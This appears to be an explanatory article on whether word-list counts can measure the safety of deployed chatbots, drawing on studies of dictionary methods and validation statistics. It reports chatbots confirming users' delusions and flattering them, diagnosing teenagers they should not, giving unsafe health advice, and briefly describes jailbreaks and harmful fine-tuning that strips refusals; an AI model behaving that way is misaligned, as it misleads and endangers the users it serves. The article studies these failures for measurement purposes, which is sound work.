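# Can word lists measure whether a deployed chatbot is safe?

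## What does a word-list metric count, and what does "safe" mean for a chatbot in use?

A word-list metric is a number that a program computes by counting how often terms from a fixed list appear in a text. For a chatbot, the text is its replies, and the list (also called a lexicon or dictionary) contains terms such as slurs, crisis words and stock phrases of refusal. Researchers, companies and journalists read the number as a sign of how safe the chatbot is. Counting takes little computation, gives the same answer every time and works on millions of replies, and anyone can inspect the list.

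Word-list analysis, also called dictionary analysis, is much older than chatbots. *A New Semisupervised Technique for Polarity Analysis using Masked Language Models* (Watanabe, 2026) describes it as old but still popular in communication research. Whether it can measure chatbot safety depends on what the program counts and what "safe" means.

### Two formulas

The simpler formula is a share of replies:

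$$\text{share of replies} = \frac{\text{replies with at least one listed term}}{\text{all replies}}$$

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2022) used this formula in *SAFETYKIT*, a toolkit for testing chatbots. Their word list was the English part of a public file titled "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words".

HONEST is a similar score. A researcher gives a language model unfinished sentences of the form "The ... is known for", with a word for a man or a woman in the gap, and checks the *k* most likely completions of each for words in HurtLex, a multilingual list of hurtful words. The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) describes the score as the proportion of completions that contain hurtful language. *FairLangProc* (2025), which presents a software package, writes it as the number of hurtful words divided by the number of completions. The two formulas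 give the same result for one-word completions but can differ for longer ones, because the second counts a completion with two hurtful words twice and the first counts it once.

The other common formula is a share of words. Watanabe writes it for a single document as

$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i g_i f_i$$

where *N* is the number of words in the document, $f_i$ is how often word *i* occurs, and $g_i$ is 1 if the word is on the list and 0 if not. For a chatbot, one can treat all its replies as a single long document.

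The two formulas can rank the same chatbots in opposite orders. Suppose two bots each give 100 replies of 50 words. Bot A produces ten swear words, all in one reply, while Bot B produces one in each of five replies.

| | Replies with a swear word | Swear words | Share of replies | Share of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot A | 1 | 10 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Bot B | 5 | 5 | 5% | 0.1% |

The share of replies that contain swearing is five times as high for Bot B, but the share of words that are swear words is twice as high for Bot A. Both calculations are correct. The share of replies is closer to how many people encounter any swearing, while the share of words gives more weight to a single reply full of it.

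The share of replies containing a listed word also depends on reply length. Suppose one word in a thousand is a listed word, scattered at random. A 50-word reply then has a chance of $1 - 0.999^{50}$, about 5%, of containing at least one. For a 400-word reply, the chance is about 33%. A chatbot that writes long replies can therefore look far worse on this measure than one that writes short replies, even though listed words make up 0.1% of the words in both.

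The length of the list also affects both numbers. According to Watanabe, an accurate estimate needs hundreds to thousands of words, and a shorter list gives an estimate that is too low. This may matter little when every comparison uses the same list and the underestimate is constant, but it makes results from different lists nearly impossible to compare.

### What counts as a match

A word-list metric also needs a rule for what counts as an occurrence of a term. *DialogGuard* (Luo, 2025) gives an unusually exact one for a detector of harmful chatbot replies. The detector flags a reply if it contains any list entry as a substring, ignoring capitalization. A substring can be part of a longer word, so under such a rule "hell" would match "hello" and "kill" would match "skill". Whole-word matching avoids those errors, but then "kill" no longer matches "killed" or "killing". Stemming, which removes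 suffixes before the comparison, restores those matches but also merges some words that one might want to keep separate.

Luo reduced false alarms differently, by leaving out words with many innocent uses ("manipulate", "secretly") and adding whole phrases such as "if you really loved me". Phrases are more specific than single words, but the list would miss a reply that used "truly" instead of "really".

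Variant spellings also cause problems for word lists. Nguyen, Liakata and colleagues (2019) point out in *How we do things with words* that forms like "sh!t" can badly confuse the step that splits text into words, and that someone must decide whether "cool" and "coooool" are one word. This probably matters less for chatbots, which mostly spell conventionally, than for the social media posts that many lists were made for. Inflection matters more, because a list of base forms misses the other forms of each word. It will miss more in Spanish than in English, since Romance languages have considerably more forms per word. *Alignment Backfire* (2026), a study of conversations among AI agents in 16 languages, handled this by finding and adding the word forms that its first dictionaries had missed.

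Nguyen and colleagues complain that researchers tend to under-report such choices. This is a serious omission for a word-list metric, because nobody can reproduce a percentage without both the list and the matching rule.

### What the lists contain

Lists of offensive words are the most familiar kind, but people who evaluate chatbots also count at least three other things.

Some word lists contain refusal phrases. *REFLECTOR* (2026) describes the usual way of using them in research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a chatbot into answering a harmful request. A program checks whether the reply begins with a phrase such as "Sorry, I can't", and if it does not, the researcher counts the attack as successful.

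Word lists also count crisis and topic words, including the names of drugs and treatments, mentions of suicide, and helplines. The last group is words of style or agreement. Gizmodo reported that the Washington Post went through 47,000 ChatGPT conversations and found about 17,500 cases where the chatbot reaffirmed the user's beliefs, opening with words like "yes" or "correct", roughly ten times as often as it said "no".

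The meaning of a high count depends on the list. More slurs are usually bad. More refusals are good if the requests were harmful, but a nuisance if they were harmless. A reply containing the word "suicide" may give a helpline number or describe a method. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Curbside Chatbots*, an audit of the mental health treatments that 41 language models recommended across 35,055 replies. They used a dictionary only to match brand names, aliases and abbreviations to a standard list of treatments. They used a language model to determine whether a reply recommended a treatment, advised against it, did both or only mentioned it, and had people check its work on 300 replies.

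A developer can also use a word list to block words, which is different from measuring. One method that Dinan and colleagues review stops a model from producing listed sequences of words while it writes a reply. Counting happens afterwards and doesn't change the chatbot. If a developer blocks the words on a list and then counts with the same list, the result will be zero or close to it, whatever else the chatbot does.

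### What "safe" covers

Safety is what social scientists call a construct, something one wants to measure but cannot observe directly. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. If we start from that definition, the safety of a chatbot in use depends on how often its replies harm the people who use it, and how badly.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) took a measurement in this form. They used language models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on several scales from none to severe. One scale measured "reality distortion potential", the potential of a conversation to give the user false beliefs. Failing to correct a mistaken statistic is mild on this scale, and confirming a delusion is severe. Severe cases made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100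 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases daily.

This rate measures potential harm, because what a user goes on to believe or do mostly happens outside the transcript. In 0.048% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it. They consider this a likely lower bound, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never come back to say so.

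A rate also depends on the unit counted. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A problem can be seven times as common per user as per message because most of what an affected person types is ordinary. These figures count signs of difficulty in users, not bad replies, but rates of harm can differ by unit in the same way. Even a whole conversation can be too small a unit. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes risks that become visible only across several conversations, where the later one looks harmless when read alone.

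"In use" also excludes deliberately difficult test conversations, which make up much of safety testing. In its safety report for GPT-5.1, OpenAI separates measurements on live traffic, which can show how common a problem is, from offline tests that are closer to a worst case. A failure rate from a worst-case test can help compare two models, but it does not measure how often users come to harm.

### Harm without offensive words

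Dinan and colleagues divide the ways a chatbot can do harm into three, and their names for them are handy.

In the *instigator* effect, the chatbot itself produces harmful content. Their example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft shut down because of its offensive language. Lists of offensive words suit this kind of harm best, though not perfectly. Another of their examples is a bot that announced "Santa Claus is definitely dead", which is harmful only if a child is reading.

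In the *yea-sayer* effect, the chatbot goes along with harmful content from the user. When a tester suggested to Zo, another Microsoft bot, that women exaggerate their problems at work, Zo replied "Heck women :(". In some more worrying recent conversations that Sharma and colleagues analyzed, users believed that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them, and Claude answered with "CONFIRMED" and "you're absolutely right", words that would be fine in a reply about arithmetic.

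The *impostor* effect occurs when a chatbot gives a false impression of what it is or what it can do, particularly by giving advice it is not competent to give. In a 2018 study that Dinan and colleagues cite, a person taking the opioid OxyContin asked Siri how many drinks they could have that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 p.m., and the person concluded that it was safe to drink until then. The researchers judged that this could have resulted in death.

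Current chatbots are far more fluent than Siri was in 2018, but they still overreach. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) tested 18 chatbots in mental health conversations with adolescent users. In one example, the chatbot declines to make a diagnosis and keeps to that if the teenager accepts it, but if the teenager keeps asking, it says by the seventh message that the teenager has depression. With no added instructions, Claude Opus 5.5 failed 62 of 140 ratings on medical and therapeutic boundaries when each scenario was scored by its worst version.

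Yea-sayer and impostor harms can occur without any offensive words. Dinan and colleagues consider both unique to conversation, and they note that a yea-sayer reply may be unsafe only because of what came before it. A list that included phrases like "you have depression" might catch some cases. But whoever writes the list would have to guess the wording in advance, and the same words are appropriate when a chatbot is summarizing a doctor's letter.

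### How to tell whether a flag is right

Researchers test a word list by comparing its flags with a more reliable judgment of which replies are harmful. Here is an invented example with 1,000 replies.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 940 | 970 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- **Prevalence** is the true share of replies that are harmful: 50 of 1,000, or 5%.
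- **Precision** is the share of flagged replies that are harmful: 20 of 30, or 67%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful replies that the list flags: 20 of 50, or 40%.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of harmless replies that the list flags: 10 of 950, or about 1%.

The word-list metric for this chatbot would be 3%, the share of replies flagged, but 5% of replies are actually harmful. Precision, the share of flagged replies that are harmful, also depends heavily on how common harm is. If harm is much rarer than in this table, most flags can be false even with a good detector.

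Cohen's kappa measures how well two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the list's flags and the true labels were unrelated. In the table, the two agree on 960 of 1,000 replies, so $p_o$ is 0.96. Kappa is only 0.48 despite this high agreement, because most replies are harmless and unflagged, which makes $p_e$ 0.923. A list that never flagged anything would agree with the true labels 95% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

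Word lists can agree closely with human annotators when the target is narrow. *Alignment Backfire* reports a kappa above 0.85 between its keyword counts and manual annotation of 200 utterances. Its word lists covered particular kinds of content, such as sexual or protective language, which are much easier to define than harm.

The better judgment usually comes from one of three sources. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories such as safe and unsafe. An LLM judge is a large language model that rates another model's replies, usually by following written instructions. A human rating is a person's judgment of a reply, also based on written instructions.

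Luo compared a word list, a general-purpose classifier and several LLM judges against human labels, on test sets where roughly half of the replies were harmful. For mental manipulation, every reply the word list flagged was harmful (a precision of 1.00), but it flagged only 14% of the harmful replies (a recall of 0.14). The classifier had a recall of 0.98 and a precision of 0.53, and single LLM judges had recalls of 0.95 to 1.00 and precisions of 0.61 to 0.70. The list did best on privacy violations, where it still missed half of the harmful replies. Luo built the lists for precision, so some of this gap in recall is by design.

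Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Psychiatrists and psychologists who rated ChatGPT's replies in serious mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, without correcting for chance agreement. If each clinician had marked half of the replies as undesirable, the corrected figure (kappa) would be 0.42 to 0.54. A more uneven split would make it lower.

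## What have social scientists learned about when word lists can be trusted?

Social scientists were checking word counts against human readers, surveys and stock prices long before anyone applied word counts to chatbots. Searching texts for telltale wording goes back at least to the early 1600s, when people searched hymns for words that threatened a religious group (Loughran and McDonald, 2011, *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?*).

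Chan, Bajjalieh and colleagues (2021) date the use of word lists on computers to a 1963 paper by Stone and Hunt. That work led to the General Inquirer, a Harvard program whose dictionary sorts words into 182 categories, including "positive", "negative" and "pain". In the 1990s, social psychologists at the University of Texas developed Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), now one of the most popular tools of this kind. According to Watanabe, LIWC's makers build a list by collecting candidate words from dictionaries and thesauruses, having three independent judges pick the relevant ones, and then dropping words that are rare or behave inconsistently in example texts. The judges do not assess the documents in which people will later count these words.

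The political scientists Justin Grimmer and Brandon Stewart argue in *Text as Data* (2013) that anyone who uses a word list must validate it anew for each use, because a list that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Even a well-known list needs this validation. Chan and colleagues computed 37 dictionary scores on a single collection of news and got a wide range of results.

### "Negative" words in company reports

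Finance researchers had been using the General Inquirer's list of negative words to gauge the tone of company news. Loughran and McDonald applied that list to 50,115 annual reports from 8,341 US firms, filed between 1994 and 2008 and containing about 2.5 billion words. By their classification, 73.8% of the matches were words that typically aren't negative in a financial document. The most frequent match was "tax", followed closely by "costs". Another match, "vice", appeared mostly in the job title "vice-president".

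They then wrote their own list. They considered how companies most likely use each word that occurred in at least 5% of the reports, and chose 2,337 negative words. About half are also on the Harvard list. The rest include "restated", "litigation" and "felony".

To compare the lists, they looked at share prices. If investors care about tone, firms with gloomier reports should do worse than the market in the days after filing. With the new list, they did: when Loughran and McDonald sorted the reports into five groups by their share of negative words, returns fell from each group to the next. The Harvard list gave no consistent pattern. A regression with controls for firm size, industry and several other factors agreed, with a t-statistic of −2.64 for the new list and −1.35 for the old one. (Anything beyond about ±2 usually counts as statistically significant.)

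The two lists' scores had a correlation of 0.70 across reports, so a list can agree fairly well with a better one and still not work. Even with the better list, the whole regression, including the controls, explained only about 2.5% of the variation in returns.

Loughran and McDonald also separate two kinds of wrong match, a distinction that matters well beyond finance. Some words, such as "costs", add noise because they turn up in company reports for reasons that have little to do with how the firm is doing. Words such as "mine" are more dangerous because they reflect the firm's industry. "Mine" made up over a quarter of all "negative" matches in the 1999 report of Coeur d'Alene Mines, and "cancer" was the tenth most common match among drug companies. A researcher might therefore link "negative" reports to poor results only because mining had a bad year.

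They could repair some of the noise by no longer treating all matches alike. They gave word *i* in report *j* the weight

$$w_{i,j} = \frac{1+\log(tf_{i,j})}{1+\log(a_j)} \cdot \log\frac{N}{df_i}$$

where $tf_{i,j}$ is how often the word occurs in the report, $a_j$ is the average word count in the report, *N* is the number of reports and $df_i$ is the number of reports that contain the word. The first factor dampens repetition, and the second shrinks the weight of words that occur almost everywhere. "Loss", for example, occurs 1.79 million times and in more than 90% of the reports, so it loses most of its influence. With these weights the t-statistics were −3.16 for the Harvard list and −3.11 for the new one, so the general list did about as well as the specialized one. The weights are no cure for "mine", however. A word that is common in a few reports and absent from most others may even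 gain weight from the second factor.

García, Hu and Rohrer (2022), in *The colour of finance words*, used an algorithm to choose words by how stock prices had reacted to them. Their lists predicted price movements in new data better than Loughran and McDonald's hand-made ones did.

### One pager on September 11

In 2010 Mitja Back, Albrecht Küfner and Boris Egloff published a study of pager messages sent in the US on September 11, 2001. WikiLeaks had put the data online, 573,000 records from over 85,000 pagers (Mainz University, *Sadness, fear, anger*, 2010). The researchers counted LIWC's words for sadness, anxiety and anger through the day. The count of anger words climbed steadily and ended almost ten times as high as it began. The university's announcement connected this rise to the discrimination and confrontational politics of the following years.

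Pury (2011), in *Automation Can Lead to Confounds in Text Analysis*, searched the messages for each anger word and looked at the 16,624 matches in context. Of these, 5,974 (36%) came from nearly identical automatic messages to a single pager, each reporting that a computer needed a reboot and marking the problem "CRITICAL", a word that was on LIWC's anger list. The reboot messages began at 11:42 a.m. and by mid-afternoon were arriving at about 552 an hour, while total traffic was falling.

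When Pury removed that pager, the correlation between time of day and anger words per message dropped from 0.84 to 0.20. Messages still contained about twice as many anger words after the first attack as before it (0.039 per message against 0.019), but there was no clear rise after that. Within days, Back and colleagues conceded that the automatic messages "did distort our findings for anger", but not those for sadness or anxiety, according to Miller-McCune's *Sept. 11 Mood Study Based on Texting Is Flawed*.

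The false matches distorted the results so much because they increased over the day, and the study was about change over the day. If they had made up a constant share of the traffic, they would have raised the anger curve without changing its slope.

After a 2002 reform, most annual reports came with a standard certification by the chief executive that includes the words "untrue", "weaknesses" and "fraud", so Loughran and McDonald left such attachments out of their word count. Chatbots also produce stock text. If a company starts adding a standard helpline notice to some replies, a count of crisis words will jump on that date even if the rest of each reply stays the same.

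### Happy words in unhappy counties

*Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020) compared the language of over a billion tweets from 1,208 US counties with 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey on well-being. People in counties with more positive words tended to be less satisfied with their lives, the opposite of what one would expect. The correlation with life satisfaction was −0.21 for LIWC's positive-emotion list and −0.27 for LabMT, a list of some 10,000 words that raters had scored from sad to happy.

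A few words caused much of the error. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of LIWC's positive matches, and people used them more in counties with lower incomes and lower well-being. "Lol" can mark amusement, but also irony, flirting or sympathy. When Jaidka and colleagues deleted these three words, LIWC's correlation with happiness rose from −0.13 to +0.13. Deleting 15 words from LabMT raised its correlation from −0.07 to +0.16. The fix is encouragingly simple, but they needed the survey to know which words to delete.

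In the same test, LIWC's negative-emotion words did correlate with well-being in the expected direction, and so did a shorter positive list restricted to less ambiguous words. Reweighting both the Twitter users and the survey respondents to match the census changed the results little, so an unrepresentative sample was not the main problem.

Models trained on labelled text or survey answers did better than the lists. The best reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64, partly because they had learned from county tweets and the Gallup answers themselves. Some of that success probably comes from detecting wealth, which can help predict well-being but isn't the same thing. Words like "taxes" and "mortgages" sound gloomy but are associated with prosperous places, and most of the associations shrank considerably once the researchers controlled for income and education.

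### What counting assumes

These studies checked word counts against outside facts such as prices and surveys. *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis* (van Atteveldt and colleagues, 2021) instead compared them with people's readings of the same texts. It tested trained coders, crowd workers, many dictionaries and several kinds of machine learning on Dutch headlines about the economy. The humans did best, machine learning came next, and none of the dictionaries came close to acceptable validity. The machine-learning models it tested are now old, and newer ones may match or beat the humans, but that would not make the dictionaries any more valid.

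Why should counting do so badly? Eisenstein (2016), in *Unsupervised Learning for Lexicon-Based Classification*, worked out what would have to be true for it to be the best possible method. Take two opposed lists, say positive and negative words, and the usual rule that a text belongs to whichever list has more matches in it. Eisenstein showed that this rule is a special case of naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats every word as a separate piece of evidence about the label. The two methods coincide under four assumptions:

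- Words on neither list are equally likely under both labels, so the lists are complete.
- Every listed word is equally predictive.
- The two lists cover equal shares of ordinary text.
- Both labels are equally common.

The second assumption says that for every listed word

$$\frac{P(\text{word} \mid \text{its own label})}{P(\text{word} \mid \text{the other label})} = \frac{1+\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

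with the same γ throughout. If γ is 0.5, each positive word is three times as likely in a positive text as in a negative one. Each match then multiplies the odds by three, and comparing the evidence reduces to comparing two counts. If "flawless" is in fact much stronger evidence than "good", the plain count throws that information away.

A word-list metric for chatbots usually has one list instead of two, but it rests on similar assumptions. It gives a mild swear word the same weight as a vicious slur, and it gives no weight to anything that isn't on the list.

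Eisenstein also derived how accurate counting should be if the assumptions held. The probability of a correct label is at least about Φ(*z*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and

$$z = \gamma\sqrt{2Ns}$$

Here *N* is the number of words in the text and *s* is the share of ordinary text that each list covers. With γ at 0.5 and *s* at 2%, a 50-word text would get the right label about 76% of the time and a 400-word text about 98% of the time. Under this formula, a longer list isn't necessarily better, because new words raise *s* but lower the average γ if they are weaker evidence than the old ones.

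Longer texts were harder to classify on all four of Eisenstein's datasets, contrary to the prediction that they would be easier. Eisenstein suspects that long reviews have a more complicated structure, in which writers make points and then take them back. Repetition also causes errors, because a second use of a word rarely adds new evidence. A scathing review of *The Joy Luck Club* will contain "joy" and "luck" many times. Counting each listed word only once per text reduces this error, and earlier research on trained classifiers had found that a word's presence predicts better than its frequency.

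### Why a million replies may not help

It's tempting to think that these errors wash out in a large enough sample. Some do. Suppose the count for each reply is off by a random amount with variance σ², plus a constant bias *b*. Averaged over *n* independent replies, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

and only the second term shrinks as *n* grows.

The invented chatbot from the previous section, with 5% harmful replies and 3% flagged ones, shows what this means in practice. With 1,000 replies, the 95% margin of error around the flagged share is about 1.1 percentage points. With a million replies it is about 0.03 points, and the estimate is still 3%. The extra data have made the wrong answer more precise. (Moving from the flagged share to the harmful share takes a statistical correction and some human labels.)

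Watanabe's work shows that averaging can help. In about 92,000 articles from the newspaper *China Daily*, a language model's scores correlated with LIWC's at only 0.37 for achievement and 0.67 for health. For daily averages, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.92, so much of the disagreement over single articles evidently cancelled out. But this was agreement between two automatic methods, and averaging would not remove any error they share.

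Jaidka and colleagues found a case where aggregation may have made a word list misleading. Among 2,321 Facebook users they surveyed, LIWC's positive words had a correlation of +0.04 with well-being, which is nearly useless but in the right direction. Across counties, the correlation was stronger but negative. The platforms differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but aggregation seems to have removed the noise between individuals and left a regional difference in how people talk.

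Adding more documents doesn't correct for random error in one common situation, when a researcher uses noisy scores for single documents to explain something else. The noise makes the estimated relation weaker than the true one. If half of the variation in the scores is noise, a simple regression will find about half of the true slope. Words like "costs" in the company reports have this effect.

A constant bias, such as the underestimate from a short list, does less harm when the aim is to compare. The failures above came from biases that varied with the industry, hour of the day or county income being compared. Comparing two chatbots, or two versions of one chatbot, therefore requires checking whether the list makes the same mistakes at the same rate on both. A new version that writes in a different style could easily change the mistakes or their rate.

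### The case for lists

Van der Veen and Bleich (2024) defend word lists in *The advantages of lexicon-based sentiment analysis in an age of machine learning*. They accept that lists may be somewhat less accurate than trained models and large language models, but argue that lists generalize and don't depend on the domain. The company reports are some evidence against domain independence, at least for a single list with plain counts.

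Reagan (2017), in *Towards a Science of Human Stories*, tested six dictionary methods on four collections of text and gave them a more limited defence. The methods were unsuitable for single sentences but generally robust on longer texts. They were useful for understanding a text if the list covered enough of its words and scored them on a continuous scale. Eisenstein's results on longer reviews conflict with the finding about length, so a longer text does not by itself guarantee reliable results.

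The best argument for word lists may be that people can trace their errors to specific words. Pury found the reboot messages with a spreadsheet's search function. Loughran and McDonald chose the Harvard list partly because it was public, which let them see exactly which words drove the totals. Jaidka and colleagues could trace an absurd result to "lol". A trained model can make errors just as bad, and it is much harder to find the word responsible.

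Word lists can also be good enough for a narrow question. Nguyen and colleagues discuss a study of whether Reddit reduced hate speech when it closed several forums in 2015. The researchers measured hate speech by the presence of particular words and compared the closed forums with similar ones that Reddit had left open. The words came mostly from young white men writing in English, so the researchers can't generalize the result to all hate speech. Nguyen and colleagues consider that acceptable as long as the researchers restrict their claims to the same kind of speech and writers.

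The low cost of word lists is a weaker argument for using them than it seems. Gruda and Hasan (2019), in *Feeling Anxious?*, asked 604 people to rate the anxiety in 600 tweets, about five tweets each, and trained a model on the ratings. The model matched human judgment better than LIWC did. They recommend word counts as an alternative when there are no human labels. But anyone who follows Grimmer and Stewart's rule needs human labels to validate the list, and can use some of them to train a competing model.

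### The same demand on AI evaluation

Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach brought this way of thinking to AI in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021). They argue that computer systems constantly measure constructs, such as a person's risk of reoffending, and that the people who build these systems should test those measurements as social scientists do. They divide validity into several checks. One is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, which LIWC's positive words failed to do in the counties. Another is whether it unintentionally picks up something else, as counts of "mine" picked up the mining industry. Two more are whether it predicts what it should and what happens once people start acting on it.

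Wallach and colleagues (2025) extended the argument to chatbots and other generative systems, and in their paper's title they describe evaluating such systems as a "social science measurement challenge". They use a scheme from the political scientists Adcock and Collier, which Nguyen and colleagues also recommend. A researcher starts with the background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word like "safety", and chooses an explicit definition from it, called the systematized concept. The researcher then builds an instrument to measure the systematized concept, and finally uses it to produce numbers.

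For a chatbot, the definition might be the share of replies that encourage a delusion, and the instrument might be a list of phrases that express agreement. Writing both down lets critics dispute either one separately. Someone who starts with the list and calls the result "safety" has skipped the definition, so it is unclear what a validation study should test.

Benchmark makers often skip steps in validating their measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading conferences. The review found recurring weaknesses in how the makers defined the phenomenon they were measuring, chose the tasks and scored the answers. The paper gives "safety" as an example of an abstract quality that needs strong evidence of validity. Only about 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests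 when comparing models.

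## What does a word count miss when it ignores context?

A word list that ignores context can make two kinds of error. It can flag a harmless reply because it contains a listed term (a false alarm), or pass a harmful reply because it contains none (a miss). False alarms are easier to fix because a program can check the words around the matched term, while a miss has no matched term to check around.

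### Harmless replies that contain a listed word

Here is an invented exchange for each of six common causes.

| Cause | Exchange | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a longer word | A user asks about a spider in the bath, and the chatbot says it is harmless. | harm |
| Another meaning | A user asks how to close a frozen program, and the chatbot explains how to kill the process. | kill |
| Negation | A user asks about an email from a bank, and the chatbot says it is not a scam. | scam |
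| Quotation | A user asks why a line in an old novel upset readers, and the chatbot quotes the slur in it. | the slur |
| Medical or educational use | A user asks what naloxone does, and the chatbot says it reverses an opioid overdose. | overdose |
| Refusal that names the harm | A user wants to get into a neighbor's car, and the chatbot declines because that would be illegal. | illegal |

Dialect and reclaimed terms cause false alarms too, and those fall mainly on particular groups of speakers.

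Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, as when quoting someone. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that people who answer hateful or false statements often repeat part of them. Across 1,826 pairs of statement and answer, the longest shared run of words averaged 3.4 words. A list of hateful phrases would therefore flag many of the answers along with the hate. Word lists can wrongly flag a chatbot for the same reason when it corrects a myth or explains why a remark was offensive.

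Even a carefully built word list can raise many false alarms. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested a list of suicide terms that they had adapted to teenage slang, such as "kms" for "kill myself". In 171,468 entries labelled by trained raters, the list found 86% of those related to suicide, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini, a small and by then dated language model, found the same share, but only 36% of its flags were correct. The entries were messages and searches that teenagers typed on their phones, so these numbers don't carry over directly to chatbot replies.

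Staff then read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one group of teenagers. About half (53%) concerned suicide. Of those, only an estimated 14.5% seriously expressed the writer's own active, current suicidal thoughts or behavior. Jokes and exaggeration made up 20%, and other entries reassured a friend or worried about one. The list is decent at detecting whether a text mentions suicide, but only about one flag in thirteen correctly identifies a writer who is in danger now.

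### A harm score that can fall as a model gets worse

False alarms from refusals can reverse the direction of a score. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) studied defences against harmful fine-tuning, in which someone trains a safe model further on harmful examples until it stops refusing. One of their measures was a keyword harm score that gives a reply ten points for each listed word in it. They explain its flaws in an appendix.

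Their example is a refusal that begins "I cannot address that request. Providing this information would be harmful and illegal". The refusal scores 30 because it contains "address", "illegal" and, inside "harmful", the word "harm". A specific, dangerous answer that uses none of the listed words scores 0. "Illegal" is also on the list of phrases they use to recognize refusals, so the same word counts as evidence of harm and as evidence that the model declined.

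Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of harmful requests, its refusals average *a* points, and its other replies average *b* points. Then

$$\text{average score} = ra + (1-r)b$$

If refusals score higher on the word list than harmful answers do, a model's score falls whenever it refuses less. Suppose each refusal scores 30 and each harmful answer scores 0. A model that refuses every harmful request then averages 30, one that refuses half averages 15, and one that helps with all of them gets a perfect 0. Real dangerous answers usually contain some listed words, which makes the fall smaller or may reverse it.

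Akram and colleagues say this is why their score could fall after a successful attack. The score stayed between 19 and 32 for every method and setting they tried, or about two to three listed words per reply. A second score had the same flaw because it gave credit for any drop in the first.

### Harmful replies in ordinary words

Suppose a user asks how to stop a girlfriend from moving out. The chatbot suggests looking after her passport and bank card for a while and telling her friends that she needs some space. This is advice on how to control a partner, but no sensible list of dangerous words would match it.

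A dangerous reply can have a kind tone. A parent writes that a three-week-old baby has a temperature of 39°C. A fever at that age needs urgent medical attention, but the chatbot says that fevers are very common, recommends plenty of cuddles and suggests waiting until Monday to see how she is.

Real conversations contain similar advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines the ChatGPT histories that 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated for pay. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated the safety of the 15,555 conversations about health on a scale from 1 to 7. About one in five scored 3 or lower, which the researchers call high-risk. In one of these, ChatGPT listed only harmless causes for chest pain during exertion. In another it suggested diet and exercise for severe anemia, and in a third it advised against a tuberculosis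 test for an infant exposed to the disease.

These flags, like the ratings of Claude's conversations, measure potential harm. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific failure in each. That is some evidence that the flags are accurate, although no clinician checked them.

In 56 of the 128, the failure was at least partly an omission: ChatGPT didn't refer the user to a professional, or it played down how serious the situation was. A program could flag replies that never mention a doctor, but it would have to identify which questions call for one, and most health questions don't. Good and bad medical replies also share much of their vocabulary. A medical-topic classifier tested in *On the Safety of Conversational Models* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) flagged safe replies such as "maybe you should see a doctor".

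### Replies that are unsafe only because of the message before them

A user writes, "I haven't eaten since Tuesday and I finally feel in control." The chatbot answers, "That's real discipline. Well done." The same answer would be fine for someone who had finished a week of piano practice.

Sun and colleagues built a dataset called DiaSafety from cases like this. It contains about 11,500 message-reply pairs in five categories: offending the user, ignoring a risk to the user's health, giving medical advice without the expertise, agreeing with something toxic, and expressing bias. Most of the pairs came from Reddit. The rest came from existing datasets or from chatbots of the time, which the researchers prompted with messages likely to produce bad replies.

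The researchers then removed replies that looked unsafe on their own. They first discarded any that scored above 0.3 on Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. Crowd workers then read each remaining reply without the message before it, and the researchers kept only those judged safe. For three of the categories, other workers read the message and reply together and decided by a majority of three whether the reply was safe in context. Their agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.24 to 0.50 depending on the category. For medical advice and toxic agreement, classifiers did most of this labelling, and human checks found them right more than 92% of the time.

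Given only the replies in the resulting data, Detoxify caught 5.3% of the unsafe ones and Perspective, a widely used toxicity service, caught 6.3%. Detoxify's score is low partly because the researchers had used it to filter the data. Neither tool is a word list, but a list of offensive words would have been limited to the same information.

Missing context matters more for some kinds of harm than for others. Sun and colleagues trained their own classifier on the dataset, with and without the preceding message. Without it, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 94.5 to 90.9 for medical advice, but from 85.2 to 63.0 for replies that offend the user. The researchers suspect that words for medicines and suggestions are enough to identify medical advice, so a word list might detect it well enough. But in 2021 they counted any such advice from a general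 chatbot as unsafe. Most of the ChatGPT health conversations in the four-country study got a rating of 6 or 7, so a list that flagged all medical advice today would mostly flag good replies.

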